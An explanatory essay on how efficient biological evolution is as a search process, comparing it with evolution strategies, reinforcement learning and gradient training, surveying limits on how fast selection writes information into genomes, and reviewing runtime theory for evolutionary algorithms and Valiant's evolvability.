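# How efficient evolution is as a search, and what simulating it would cost

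## Evolution as a search, and the units in which searches are compared

Biological evolution is the only known process that has produced general intelligence without a designer. Researchers who want to know how hard it is to produce general intelligence, and how much computing it might take to do so again, therefore often start from evolution. They ask how efficient evolution was as a search, whether a computer search could reach the same result with less computing, and how much computing a simulation of evolution would need.

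The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early form of the argument in 1976. He compared intelligence with heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects showed to be possible long before people managed it. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers argued more compactly that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, so people can probably do the same before long. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set out both versions and separated two claims within them. The first is that evolution's success shows the problem to be fairly tractable, whatever method engineers use. The second is that engineers could run evolution itself on fast enough computers, a claim that can only be judged with numerical estimates. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra used such estimates in a draft report on when AI might transform the world, which Epoch AI, a research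 organisation, has summarised.

### Natural selection as a procedure

Natural selection searches by repeating four steps. Offspring vary because copying DNA introduces mutations and sex shuffles the parents' genes. Each offspring's life then tests the genes it received. Some offspring leave more young than others. Those young inherit their parents' genes, so the genes that helped the parents reproduce become more common in the next generation.

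A trial, or fitness evaluation, is one test of one candidate. In evolution, it is one life. Each trial returns very little information. A gazelle that dies young of a weak tendon and one that dies young of poor eyesight give the same result, no offspring. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, describes evolution as a kind of reinforcement algorithm that runs over generations, with the number of progeny as the reward signal.

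### Four ways to make a robot walk

For example, a four-legged robot might be controlled by a small neural network that reads its sensors and sets target positions for its joints twenty times a second. The network has 10,000 adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. They start out random, so the robot falls over. A trial is one 20-second attempt at walking, scored by the distance covered.

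An **evolutionary algorithm** might start with a hundred random networks, score each one, keep the best ten, and fill the next generation with altered copies of them. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (Hannun, 2021) lists what a programmer has to supply: a way of encoding the candidate, a fitness function that scores it, and a rule for reproduction. These stay fixed in most such algorithms, but in nature they kept evolving too.

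An **evolution strategy** keeps a single network and asks which way to move it. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used this update:

θ ← θ + α · (1/nσ) · Σ Fᵢεᵢ

Here θ is the list of weights, εᵢ is the i-th of n random perturbations, σ sets the size of the perturbations, Fᵢ is the score of the network with that perturbation added, and α is the step size. The update moves the weights towards perturbations that scored well. Salimans and colleagues tested perturbations in opposite pairs, so a low score for one counts as evidence for the other. Each trial still returns only one number, the total score.

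**Reinforcement learning** (RL) usually puts the randomness in the actions. The robot tries slightly different leg movements and gets a reward at every step, such as one for its current forward speed. The algorithm then makes well-rewarded actions more likely, using calculus to work out how each weight influenced the choice of action. Each trial gives 400 rewards, compared with one score for the evolution strategy, but it is hard to tell which of the 400 actions produced them. In the simplest form of the method, as Salimans and colleagues show, the noise in the estimate grows almost in proportion to the number of steps, while an evolution strategy's does not. Many RL systems therefore train a second network, the critic, to predict future reward.

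**Gradient training** in its pure form differentiates the whole chain from weights to score. This is routine when the error is a formula, as in classifying images. For a robot, the chain includes physics, and a foot hitting the ground causes a sudden jump that is hard to differentiate. *Learning Quadruped Locomotion Using Differentiable Simulation* (Song, Kim and Scaramuzza, 2024) describes a way around this, which runs an accurate simulator forwards but computes gradients backwards through a smoother, simplified model of the body. One simulated robot learned to walk from 1,000 updates of 24 time steps each. PPO, a standard RL algorithm, failed under the same conditions, although it gained more than the gradient method did when both had many robots. Gradient training requires a usable model of the physics and a smooth measure of error, so a yes-or-no reward alone is not enough. Nobody has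 a formula that links a nucleotide to a gazelle's number of grandchildren, so evolution could not use this method.

### Trials, computation, energy and time

There are four common ways to measure the resources a search uses. Sample efficiency is measured by the number of trials or the amount of experience. Computation is the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP; FLOP/s is the rate at which a machine performs them. Energy is measured in joules, and elapsed time is wall-clock time. A method can do well on one measure and poorly on another, as a calculation with invented numbers shows.

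Suppose that running the robot's network for one walk takes one unit of computation. An evolution strategy needs 8,000 walks and does almost no other arithmetic. An RL method needs 1,000 walks, but it stores each one and goes over it 20 times to adjust the weights. Each pass takes three units, in line with Salimans and colleagues' estimate that doing without gradients saves about two thirds of the computation per episode. So each RL walk uses 61 units.

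| | Evolution strategy | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 8,000 | 1,000 |
| Computation, networks only | 8,000 units | 61,000 units |
| Computation, if simulating the physics of a walk adds 20 units | 168,000 units | 81,000 units |
| Energy for the motors of a physical 100-watt robot | 16 million joules | 2 million joules |
| Elapsed time, one physical robot | 44 hours | 5.6 hours |
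| Elapsed time, 400 real-time simulators | 7 minutes | 5.6 hours, if it updates after every walk |

The evolution strategy uses less computation overall as long as simulating the physics of a walk takes less than about 7.6 units of computation. Above that, the method that needs fewer walks also uses less computation. The computation each trial takes therefore matters as much as the number of trials.

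Work with real robots shows the same trade-off. In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) used RL to teach a physical four-legged robot to walk in 20 minutes, from about 20,000 time steps of experience. They compare this with an earlier project that also took 20 minutes, with a different robot, but used 14.7 million simulated steps, 735 times as many. Smith and colleagues needed so few steps partly because they made many more updates per step, and in such methods computation can overtake data collection as the bottleneck.

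Elapsed time is probably the least informative of the four, since it depends heavily on how much hardware runs at once. Salimans and colleagues' evolution strategy taught a simulated humanoid to walk in about 11 hours on 18 processor cores, or in 10 minutes on 1,440. Elapsed time fell by a factor of 66, while core-hours rose slightly, from about 200 to 240. RL can also exploit parallel hardware. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained walking controllers for two humanoid robots in 15 minutes on a single consumer graphics card, simulating thousands of robots in parallel. Evolution took a long time but was enormously parallel. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate of 10^19 insects alive today.

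### Evolution outside, learning inside

Unlike the robot in the example, whose abilities all came from one search, an animal is the product of two. Zador describes them as nested loops, with evolution as the outer loop, acting over generations, and learning as the inner loop, acting within a single life. Evolution cannot directly adjust a synapse. It changes genomes, a genome guides the growth of a brain, and the brain then learns from experience. One trial in the outer loop can therefore contain an entire inner search. Shulman and Bostrom expect the fitness test to take the most computation in any attempt to evolve intelligence, because it would plausibly have to include brain development, learning and thinking.

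Zador attributes most of what most animals can do to the outer loop, evolution, rather than to learning within a lifetime. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders can hunt as soon as they hatch. He doubts that any learning algorithm could produce such abilities from so little experience.

Yet the genome cannot contain a wiring diagram of a large brain. Zador's calculation starts with the human genome's roughly 3 × 10^9 nucleotides, which at two bits each hold 6 × 10^9 bits, or somewhat under a gigabyte. The brain has about 10^11 neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, so at least 10^14 connections. Identifying the target of one connection among 10^11 neurons takes log₂(10^11), or about 37 bits, so the full list would need 3.7 × 10^15 bits. On these figures the genome is too small by a factor of about 600,000, even if it did nothing except describe the brain. Zador calls this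 at least six orders of magnitude, an order of magnitude being a factor of ten. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, 2024) later put the gap at five to six orders for the cortex alone, which seems the safer way to state it. The argument does not apply to very small brains. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and its genome has ample room to list every connection.

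Zador concludes that the genome of an animal with a large brain must hold rules for wiring, such as "connect to your nearest neighbours", and that selection acts on those rules. Shuvaev and colleagues used artificial networks to test whether short rules can encode competence at a task or only regular patterns. They trained a network with about 600,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits, and alongside it a smaller "genome" network that generated the large network's weights. A genome 322 times smaller than the network it described produced a network that got 94% of digits right before any training of its own, against about 98% for a fully trained one. On a harder task with colour photographs, the corresponding figures were 76% and 89%, with 92-fold compression.

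So compact rules can encode a specific skill, at least at compression factors in the hundreds. The biological gap is a thousand or more times wider. Shuvaev and colleagues used gradient descent for both loops, so their experiment doesn't show how fast evolution could find such rules. Zador's arithmetic limits the size of what evolution found, but it doesn't show how many trials the search took or how a finished brain divides between innate structure and learning.

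Because both evolution and lifetime learning shape a brain, it is unclear what the training of an artificial network should be compared with. Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as good a name as "supervised learning", because a network that starts from random weights has to acquire both what an animal inherits and what it learns. Hannun attributes most of the computation behind human intelligence to evolution, and notes that the two timescales differ by a factor of about 10^9. In Cotra's framework, as Epoch AI summarises it, the computation done by one person's brain from birth to age 32 suggests a training requirement of 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP. Counting all nervous systems since the first neurons gives about 10^41 FLOP. These estimates are at least thirteen orders of magnitude apart, so a training run that looks wasteful compared with one person's development can look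 very efficient compared with evolution.

Neither comparison fits well. A network begins training without an animal's inherited skills, which is a reason to compare its training to evolution. But its designers have already chosen an architecture and a training method, and Hannun treats the succession of research papers and software behind those choices as an evolutionary process. The FLOP count of a single training run does not include that process.

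### Three costs that are easy to confuse

People who ask what evolution cost may have any of three quantities in mind.

1. **The computation evolution performed.** This is a historical quantity. In practice estimates count the activity of nervous systems, converted into FLOP at some assumed rate per neuron.
2. **The cost of copying evolution on a computer.** This includes simulating the nervous systems, and also whatever bodies and surroundings the simulated animals need in order to be tested.
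3. **The least an engineer would need** to reach the same result by any method at all.

Simulating evolution can take far more computation than evolution itself performed, because evolution had a physically realistic world "for free", as Shulman and Bostrom put it, and a simulation has to compute one. A physical robot, for example, falls over without anyone calculating the fall, whereas a simulated one needs a physics engine.

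An engineer could simply copy evolution, so the minimum computation an engineer needs can't exceed what copying takes, provided the copy would work. Shulman and Bostrom point out that every civilisation will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, even if that happens on almost none of the planets with life. If intelligence evolved on Earth by luck, a single faithful re-run would probably fail, and the computation needed for copying would have to include many attempts.

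The engineer's minimum has no fixed relation to the computation evolution performed. It could be much lower, because natural selection was not directed at intelligence and much of the computation went to other things. Hannun cites aircraft, which engineers designed from the principles of aerodynamics without re-evolving a wing. The minimum could also be higher, if intelligence turns out to need a rich environment that would have to be simulated too. Cotra's "evolution anchor" uses the computation evolution performed, 10^41 FLOP, as an estimate of what training a transformative AI system would require. This is a hypothesis about how the two quantities relate, and Cotra gave it a weight of 10%.

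## How much information selection can write into a genome

Natural selection acts on little more than the number of offspring each organism leaves, so useful information should accumulate in genomes slowly. Geneticists have tried to calculate the rate since the 1950s. It limits how much design evolution can have produced in a given time, and therefore how long a description a computer search would have to find. Published limits range from a fraction of a bit to thousands of bits per generation, and most of the disagreement is about how sexual reproduction affects the limit.

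### From deaths to bits

In 1957 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated how many deaths it takes for natural selection to replace one version of a gene (an allele) with a better one. He found that the number does not depend on the strength of selection, as de Vladar and Barton (2011), in *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, recount. A simple case shows why. Suppose that a fraction p of an asexual population carries the better allele, and that everyone else has an extra probability s of dying before reproducing. Then in each generation:

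selective deaths, as a share of the population = s(1 − p)

rise in p ≈ s · p(1 − p)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels s and gives 1/p deaths per unit increase in p. Integrating from the starting value p₀ to 1 gives ln(1/p₀). For an allele that starts in one animal in a thousand, the total is about 6.9 deaths for every member of the population. Weaker selection spreads the same number of deaths over more generations.

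Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, converted this cost into an amount of information. He defined the information in a genetic outcome as the negative logarithm of its probability of arising by chance. An animal picked at random from the original population had probability p₀ of carrying the better allele. Once every animal carries it, selection has supplied log₂(1/p₀) bits, or about 10 bits for an allele that began at one in a thousand. This is Haldane's cost with a different base for the logarithm, so each bit requires ln 2, or 0.69, deaths per member of the population. Kimura took the cost per generation to be 0.199, a figure from his earlier theory, which is equivalent to 0.29 bits. He estimated a total on the order of 10^8 bits for the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian.

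A shorter argument leads to a similar limit. Let p be the share of offspring that have a useful combination of genes, and suppose that half of all offspring die. In the best case, every death falls on an animal without the combination, so p doubles, and log₂(1/p), the number of bits still missing, falls by one. Ten such generations take a combination from one animal in a thousand to all of them. If only a fraction f of the offspring survive, selection can supply at most log₂(1/f) bits per generation. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives the example of parents who have 16 children, of whom 2 survive to breed. One in eight survives, so the limit is 3 bits per generation. This limit applies to the whole gene pool, and real populations fall short of it because many deaths have nothing to do with genes.

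The argument depends on offspring inheriting the useful combination intact. This happens in asexual reproduction, but sexual reproduction breaks combinations up and makes new ones.

### Worden's limit on what organisms express

Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates and defends a limit he first published in 1995. If each mating pair has N offspring on average, he puts the long-run maximum at about log₂(N/2) bits per generation. In a population of constant size, two offspring per pair survive, which is a fraction 2/N, and the limit is the base-2 logarithm of the inverse of that fraction. This gives one bit for four offspring and three bits for sixteen. Worden added an argument that the limit still holds with sexual reproduction, finite populations and groups that are isolated for a time. He concedes that the mathematics was not rigorous.

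He counts bits of genetic information in the phenotype, an organism's observable form and behaviour, rather than bits of DNA. A species gains one bit if it goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to entirely blue-eyed, or if the spread of its members' weights narrows from 10 kg either side of the average to 5 kg. A species' total has no definite value, because biologists could always find another trait to measure, but the difference between two generations or two species does. All traits share the information that selection can supply, so a better immune system leaves less for a better brain.

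Worden allows that evolution can exceed the limit in the short term. If a single gene had switched off eye development in moles but left the instructions for the eye intact, a descendant species that moved above ground could recover the whole organ within a few generations, far faster than the limit permits. Worden applies the limit to the long-run average, assuming that most evolution produces new traits rather than recovering lost ones.

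### MacKay's answer: sex changes the rate

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay reached a very different result, which he repeated in a 2003 textbook. In his model, as Worden describes it, every individual has a genome of G bits, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good bits. The population doubles each generation, and then the less fit half dies.

If the bits start out random, the average genome has G/2 good ones, with a standard deviation of √G/2. The top half of a bell curve averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so one round of deaths adds about 0.4√G good bits to the average genome. For G = 10^8, that is about 4,000 in a single generation.

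An asexual population can't keep gaining on the order of √G bits per generation, where G is the size of the genome in bits. Offspring are nearly identical to their parents, so each round of selection makes the population more alike, and soon little variation remains for selection to act on. Progress then depends on new mutations, and MacKay put it at roughly one bit per generation. In a sexual population, each child gets about half of its genome from each parent. This shuffling, called recombination, recreates the variation that selection removed, so the next generation can also gain on the order of √G bits. If recombination restored all the variation every time, almost every bit would be good after about 2√G generations, which is 20,000 generations for a genome of 10^8 bits.

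The halving argument fails in MacKay's model because one death can select against bad bits at thousands of places in the genome at once. An animal that dies tends to have more bad bits than average, and its death makes all of them slightly rarer. No animal needs to have the whole good combination at the start, because recombination assembles it from parts.

### How realistic is additive fitness?

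MacKay assumed that many small genetic changes each affect fitness a little and that their effects roughly add up. Worden calls this absurd. He points out that the way a protein folds is nothing like a sum over the letters of its gene, that a chain of chemical reactions in a cell stops if one enzyme is missing, however good the others are, and that the parts of an eye or a brain have to fit together. He also objects that only an observer who already knows which bits are good can see MacKay's good bits, and that these bits have no definite relation to anything a biologist can measure in the organism.

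To show how slow evolution should be, Worden imagines a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify and raises fitness by 20%. No animal has all 40 bits by chance, so the organ has to evolve in steps, say ten of 4 bits, each raising fitness by 2%. One animal in 16 has the first 4 bits by chance. With a 2% advantage, these bits take about 130 generations to spread to half the population, and then the next step can begin. All ten steps take about 1,300 generations, so the genome gains about 0.03 bits per generation. Worden sees no way for sex to speed up the spread.

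But if the steps don't depend on each other, all ten improvements can spread through a sexual population at once, and the 40 bits then arrive in something like 130 generations. If each step is useless without the one before, sex does not help and the slow figure still applies. So the dispute is over how much of evolution consists of independent improvements.

Many small effects that multiply behave almost like effects that add, so the objection that gene effects multiply is weaker than it looks. For example, two improvements of 1% make an improvement of 2.01%. A more serious problem is epistasis, where a change is good in one genome and harmful in another. The NK model is a standard model of epistasis, and Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, describe its most extreme form, where changing any site alters the effect of a change at every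 other site. In this form, a population starting from a random genome of 5 million sites would fix only about 17 beneficial mutations before every possible single change made things worse. Without epistasis, it would eventually reach the best possible genome. Real organisms presumably fall somewhere in between, and Peck and Waxman consider interactions between genes to be ubiquitous.

Other theorists accept MacKay's central result under suitable conditions. De Vladar and Barton describe it as long understood that, when selection removes everyone below a cut-off, the information gained per generation can grow as the square root of the number of genes with sex, compared with one unit without it. Watkins's *Precision of adaptation* also finds a much higher capacity for sexual evolution, but says that using it requires distributed genetic codes, in which many sites share the work of specifying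 a trait. Biologists do find this arrangement, as studies that scan many people's genomes for variants associated with a trait commonly find many with small effects. Andrews and Salzberg's *Sexual and Asexual Paradigms in Evolution* generalised MacKay's models to help compare genetic algorithms, which recombine candidates, with random hill-climbing.

MacKay's rate therefore seems credible for a trait such as body size, while a population still has plenty of variation in that trait. It seems less credible as a long-run average for new organs, or when G is taken to be the whole genome. If only 10,000 sites contributed independently to a trait, the same arithmetic would give a gain of 40 good alleles per generation. The arithmetic also assumes that selection removes exactly the less fit half of the population, which rarely happens in nature.

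### A general bound

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a limit that covers both sexual and asexual populations and makes no assumption that gene effects add. They begin by defining information in terms of repeated evolution. Imagine re-running the same population many times, with selection and without it. If the two sets of runs end up in the same places equally often, selection has contributed nothing. The difference between them, in bits, is

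D = Σ ψ(u) · log₂(ψ(u)/φ(u))

where ψ(u) is the probability of outcome u with selection and φ(u) its probability without. If selection always puts one particular nucleotide at a site where any of the four was equally likely, D is 2 bits. If it only shifts a site with two alternatives from even odds to 60:40, D is 0.029 bits, and it takes about 34 such sites to make one bit. Information can thus sit in a genome without any single site showing much sign of selection. Hledík and colleagues note that their measure agrees with MacKay's in important special cases, which answers part of Worden's complaint that MacKay's bits have no clear meaning.

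The bound on the gain in one generation is

ΔD ≤ kN⟨C⟩

Here ΔD is the information gained. N is now the size of the population, not the number of offspring per pair. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction, and 2 for sexual reproduction if selection acts on both parents. C is the cost of selection, and the angle brackets mean its average over all the states that the population might be in. The cost measures how unequally individuals reproduce:

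C = Σ x · w · log₂ w

The sum is over the distinct genetic types, or genotypes, in the population; x is a genotype's share of the population and w is its fitness divided by the average. If half the population dies childless and the other half has twice the average number of offspring, C = ½ × 2 × log₂ 2 = 1 bit, the same as in the halving argument. But the older limits cap the gain at C, whereas this one caps it at C times the population size. If half of an asexual population of 10,000 has a fitness of 1.01 and the other half 0.99, C is 0.00007 bits, but this limit allows a gain of 0.7 bits per generation.

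D in the bound describes the whole population. The information in an individual's genome can't exceed D, and the information in the phenotype can't exceed the information in the genome, so the same upper limit applies to the total accumulated at all three levels.

#### Why weak selection gets more for its cost

The large factor N comes from letting chance contribute much of an allele's spread. Consider a new beneficial allele in one individual out of N. Even without selection, it has a 1/N chance of eventually taking over, because some families die out by luck and others spread. To guarantee that it takes over, selection would have to let only its carrier reproduce, so that the whole next generation carries it. That supplies log₂ N bits of information, and the cost of selection is also log₂ N bits.

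When an allele has a weak advantage, its frequency drifts up and down for many generations, and the advantage slightly improves its odds of ending up in everyone. Hledík and colleagues show that such weak selection can yield up to N bits of information per bit of cost. Strong selection also makes the allele spread fast, which uses fitness differences without adding to D, because D depends only on the final outcome. Kimura and Worden got stricter limits because they treated evolution as deterministic, which leaves out the random fluctuations that selection can exploit.

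Each weakly selected allele contributes very little, so the saving matters only when many are selected at the same time. MacKay's result fits within the bound, which is 20,000 bits per generation for a sexual population of 10,000 in which half the offspring die. Making 10^8 random bits good in 20,000 generations requires an average of 5,000 bits per generation.

For a population of 10,000 with sexual reproduction and a cost of 0.03 bits per generation, the ceiling is 600 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could in principle write 6×10^8 bits, a tenth of the human genome's capacity, in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think it unlikely that this happened, because some selection was probably strong, which would have raised the cost, and changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains.

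### Keeping information despite copying errors

Mutation continually damages the information selection has written into a genome, so some selection is needed just to maintain it. Yudkowsky's post contains a well-known version of the resulting limit. He argued that each harmful mutation must eventually lead to one death, so with an error rate of 10^-8 per base per generation and one bit of selection, a mammal could maintain at most about 10^8 meaningful bases, or 25 megabytes. He then warned that his own simulation of a sexual population had failed to reproduce the result. In another programmer's version of the simulation, the amount of information selection could maintain scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate.

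Theory supports the same conclusion. For a mutation rate of μ per site, de Vladar and Barton give a maximum of about 1/μ sites for asexual organisms, and as many as 1/μ² with free recombination. Recombination raises this maximum, as it does MacKay's rate of gain, because the death of an unlucky animal can remove many harmful mutations at once. The 25-megabyte figure is not reliable.

Hledík and colleagues could not prove a general bound on maintenance, but they worked out two limiting cases for a single site. Strong selection, which removes every harmful mutation as soon as it appears, maintains about ln 2/μ bits per bit of cost. Weak selection maintains up to N/(μ(1 + 4Nμ)). With a mutation rate μ of 10^-8 and a population N of 10,000, strong selection maintains about 7×10^7 bits per bit of cost and weak selection up to about 10^12, which is far more than a human genome could hold.

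A simulation of the weak case had 40 individuals with 1,000 sites, where each good allele raised fitness by 1%. Fitness effects multiplied across sites, and the sites recombined freely. Each site held 0.088 bits on average, so selection maintained 88 bits in total, at a cost of 0.0012 bits per generation. In a larger simulation with 10,000 sites, the advantage shrank once the cost reached about 0.1 bits, because strongly selected sites began to interfere with one another. Populations without recombination maintained less information at every cost. The limit on how much information a genome can hold therefore depends on its architecture, and nobody has yet calculated it for a real species.

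### Filling a human genome

Suppose that our ancestors went through one generation a year for 6×10^8 years, roughly the age of the animals, and that each generation added one bit. The total is 6×10^8 bits, or 75 megabytes, a tenth of the 6×10^9 bits that a human genome could hold. Other assumptions change the total a good deal:

| Assumptions | Bits per generation | Total over 6×10^8 years | Share of 6×10^9 bits |
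|---|---|---|---|
| One generation a year, half the offspring removed | 1 | 6×10^8 | 10% |
| One generation every five years, half removed | 1 | 1.2×10^8 | 2% |
| One generation a year, Kimura's cost | 0.29 | 1.7×10^8 | 3% |
| One generation a year, 2 survivors out of 16 | 3 | 1.8×10^9 | 30% |
| One generation a year, ceiling from Hledík and colleagues for 10,000 individuals and a cost of 0.03 bits | 600 | Reaches capacity after 10^7 years | 100% |

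The generation time in the second row is close to Worden's estimate of 100 million animal generations in half a billion years. He calculates that if a tenth of a bit per generation went to the nervous system, no animal brain could contain more than about 10 million bits of design, a little over a megabyte.

The genome's capacity may overstate how much information it holds, since much of it may be random. At least 7% of the genome is under purifying selection, meaning that small changes there usually reduce fitness. At two bits per site, that makes 49 megabytes. The total in the first row of the table is large enough to cover this, but the totals in the second and third rows are not. Peck and Waxman do this calculation and also explain why it is unreliable. In their extreme NK example, all 5 million sites end up under purifying selection, so the same method would give 10 million bits, even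 though selection had changed only about 17 sites and the rest were still random. The method can also underestimate the information. Hledík and colleagues think that regions with no detectable selection could together hold a considerable amount of information about traits that depend on many genes. The animals also inherited some information from the long period of evolution before the count starts.

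The numbers are much smaller for the human lineage. If it split from the chimpanzee lineage 6 million years ago and generations averaged 25 years, there have been 240,000 generations. At one bit per generation, selection could have added 240,000 bits, or 30 kilobytes. That total would have to cover changes to the brain as well as walking upright, diet, disease resistance and everything else. A split 7 million years ago with 20-year generations would raise the total to 44 kilobytes. With the original dates, Kimura's rate would give about 9 kilobytes, and the ceiling of 600 bits per generation would give 18 megabytes.

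Worden concludes from the low end of this range that humans share about 99% of their brain design with other primates and that the human brain is mostly a larger version of theirs. He counts 10,000 generations in the 2 million years of rapid brain growth, which would make each one 200 years long. With 25-year generations there were 80,000, but at a tenth of a bit each they still add only 8,000 bits to his 10 million. His conclusion is plausible, but the limit it rests on may not hold for traits that depend on many genes. A small addition could also have large effects, for instance by prolonging the growth of an existing structure.

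Worden also uses this arithmetic to argue against a proposal by Bolhuis, Chomsky and colleagues that merge, their term for the basic operation of grammar, arose in a single event within the last 200,000 years. If merge needed 24 bits of new design, a random change would produce it with probability 2^-24. In a population of about 2^13 people, the chance that it would arise is about 2^-11, or one in 2,000, and Worden rejects the proposal. But his threshold for dismissing an account is one in a billion. And if every birth over 8,000 generations counts as a separate trial, the expected number of such events is about four. The calculation therefore doesn't rule out a 24-bit specification, though it would rule out a much longer one.

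### Bits per generation and computation per bit

These limits cap how fast information can accumulate, without accounting for computation. Under the one-bit rule, a population of ten thousand apes and a population of a billion insects gain the same amount of information per generation, although the insects use 100,000 times as many lives. The bound of Hledík and colleagues grows with population size, so it can be restated as at most k⟨C⟩ bits per life. That is 2 bits when half of a sexual population dies each generation, and 0.06 bits when ⟨C⟩ is 0.03, as in their genome example. They point out that the designer of a genetic algorithm may well measure computation by population size, because every member needs a fitness evaluation.

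Converting lives into FLOP also requires an estimate of the computation in one life, which differs enormously between a worm and an ape. Dividing Cotra's 10^41 FLOP for all nervous systems by the 6×10^8 bits in the first row of the table would give about 10^32 FLOP per bit, but this ratio means little because the FLOP figure covers every animal that ever lived, while the bit figure covers a single line of descent. The limits also don't guarantee that useful variants exist for selection to favour, or show how many useless ones a population has to try before it finds a useful one.

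## How many trials blind search needs, in theory

The number of useless variants a search must try before it finds a useful one depends mostly on how candidates are scored. For some very simple problems, computer scientists have worked out exactly how many trials a search takes to first test the best candidate.

Much of this work uses a minimal evolutionary algorithm called the (1+1) EA, with one parent and one offspring. It starts with a random string of n bits. At each step it copies the string, flipping each bit with probability 1/n, so one bit changes on average. It keeps the copy if it scores at least as well as the original.

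### The same hundred bits, scored in different ways

In the OneMax problem, the score is the number of correct bits out of n. Suppose k bits are still wrong. A step improves the score if it flips one of those k bits and leaves the rest alone, which happens with a probability of about k/(e·n), where e is 2.718. The next improvement therefore takes about e·n/k trials, so for n = 100 the last wrong bit takes about 270. Summing from k = n down to k = 1 gives roughly e·n·ln n trials in total, or 1,252 for n = 100. Carvalho Pinto and Doerr (2018), in *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms*, quote a more precise formula that gives 1,069, because it accounts for the half of the bits that are right at the start and for steps that correct several bits at once.

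Now suppose that only the fully correct string scores anything, which is known as the needle-in-a-haystack problem. Selection then cannot guide the search. *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis* (Doerr and Kelley, 2023) derives the exact expected time, about 1.58 × 2^n trials. For n = 100 that is 2 × 10^30 trials, or about 60 trillion years at a billion trials per second. The factor of 1.58 arises because 37% of the copies contain no mutation and so retest the same string. Working through a list of all the strings would be about three times faster.

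Other scoring rules fall in between. LeadingOnes counts the correct bits from the left and stops at the first error, so the search has to find the bits in order. Theory predicts 8,573 trials for 100 bits, and Carvalho Pinto and Doerr measured an average of 8,580 over 100 runs. Doerr and Kelley also analysed a version that gives credit only for complete blocks, counted from left to right. The block figures in this table are approximate because they come from their formula for long strings.

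| What raises the score | Trials for 100 bits |
|---|---|
| Any correct bit | 1,070 |
| The next correct bit from the left | 8,570 |
| The next complete block of 10 bits | about 200,000 |
| The next complete block of 20 bits | about 50 million |
| All 100 bits at once | 2 × 10^30 |

The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of bits that must all be right at once before the score improves, but much more slowly with the total length.

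This is also the standard reply to the claim that evolution has not had enough time. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* recounts Richard Dawkins's example of a monkey typing a 28-character line from Hamlet. With 27 keys, blind typing takes about 10^40 attempts. If selection keeps each correct letter, the monkey needs about 28 × 27, or 756, keystrokes. In *There's plenty of time for evolution*, Wilf and Ewens (2010) calculated that for a word of L letters from an alphabet of K letters, selection reduces the number of mutations required from K^L to about K·log L. Both calculations assume that every correct letter helps by itself, as in OneMax.

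Evolving computer programs is often closer to a needle-in-a-haystack search. Yampolskiy (2018), in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, describes a system that took 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi" and 6,057,200 to evolve one that printed "I love all humans". He argues that nobody has evolved non-trivial software from scratch because the problem is too computationally complex.

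Larger populations do not lower the number of trials on OneMax by much. *A New Method for Lower Bounds on the Running Time* (2011) proves that for long strings, every algorithm that relies on this kind of mutation alone needs e·n·ln n trials, apart from lower-order terms. Crossover, which mixes bits from two strings, can reduce that number. Carvalho Pinto and Doerr cite a genetic algorithm with crossover whose number of trials grows only in proportion to n if it adjusts its settings as it runs.

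### Natural selection as the algorithm

The (1+1) EA keeps every improvement and rejects every setback. Real populations do neither, because a new mutation starts in a single individual and often disappears by bad luck. Paixão, Sudholt and colleagues (2015), in *First Steps Towards a Runtime Comparison of Natural and Artificial Evolution*, built this into the algorithm. They assumed that mutations are so rare that each one spreads to everyone or dies out before the next arrives. The chance that it spreads is

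P = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

where N is the population size and s is the mutation's advantage. With a thousand individuals and an advantage of 1%, P is about 2%, so the population loses 98% of such improvements.

On OneMax, this process takes on the order of n·log n/s mutations, provided that N·s is greater than about ½·ln n. When 99 of 100 bits are right, 99 possible mutations do harm and one helps. A helpful mutation is about e^(2Ns) times as likely to spread as a harmful one, and this ratio has to exceed 99 to 1, which gives the threshold. If N·s is smaller than the threshold by any constant factor, the time to reach the perfect string becomes exponential. The population still gets most of the way, and at N·s = 1.5, for example, it hovers around 95 correct bits out of 100.

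A search can sometimes go faster if it accepts changes that lower its score. Paixão and colleagues tested this on a problem with a valley of low scores between the starting side and the optimum. Their model of natural selection crossed the valley faster than the (1+1) EA by a factor exponential in the valley's width, though still slowly. In the model, large improvements also spread more readily than small ones, so the population tends to follow the steepest slope. On a problem designed to reward this, the (1+1) EA takes exponential time but the model doesn't. The model considers one mutation at a time, so it leaves out the parallel gains that sexual populations can make.

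#### Valiant's evolvability

In 2009 Leslie Valiant published a theory of evolvability, which describes what mutation and selection can learn with reasonable resources. In the theory, an organism gives a yes-or-no response in each circumstance it meets, and each circumstance has an ideal response. The organism's fitness is the degree to which its responses match the ideal ones, averaged over circumstances. A class of ideal behaviours is evolvable if a population can come arbitrarily close to any member of the class while the numbers of generations, mutants and experiences per life grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. A polynomial such as n³ grows far more slowly than an exponential such as 2^n.

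Valiant showed that rules of the form "respond if A, C and F are all present" are evolvable when all combinations of cues are equally common. Parity rules, under which an organism should respond if an odd number of cues from some hidden subset are present, are not evolvable. A rule based on any other subset agrees with the right one exactly half the time, which is no better than chance, so a nearly correct subset has no advantage that selection could act on.

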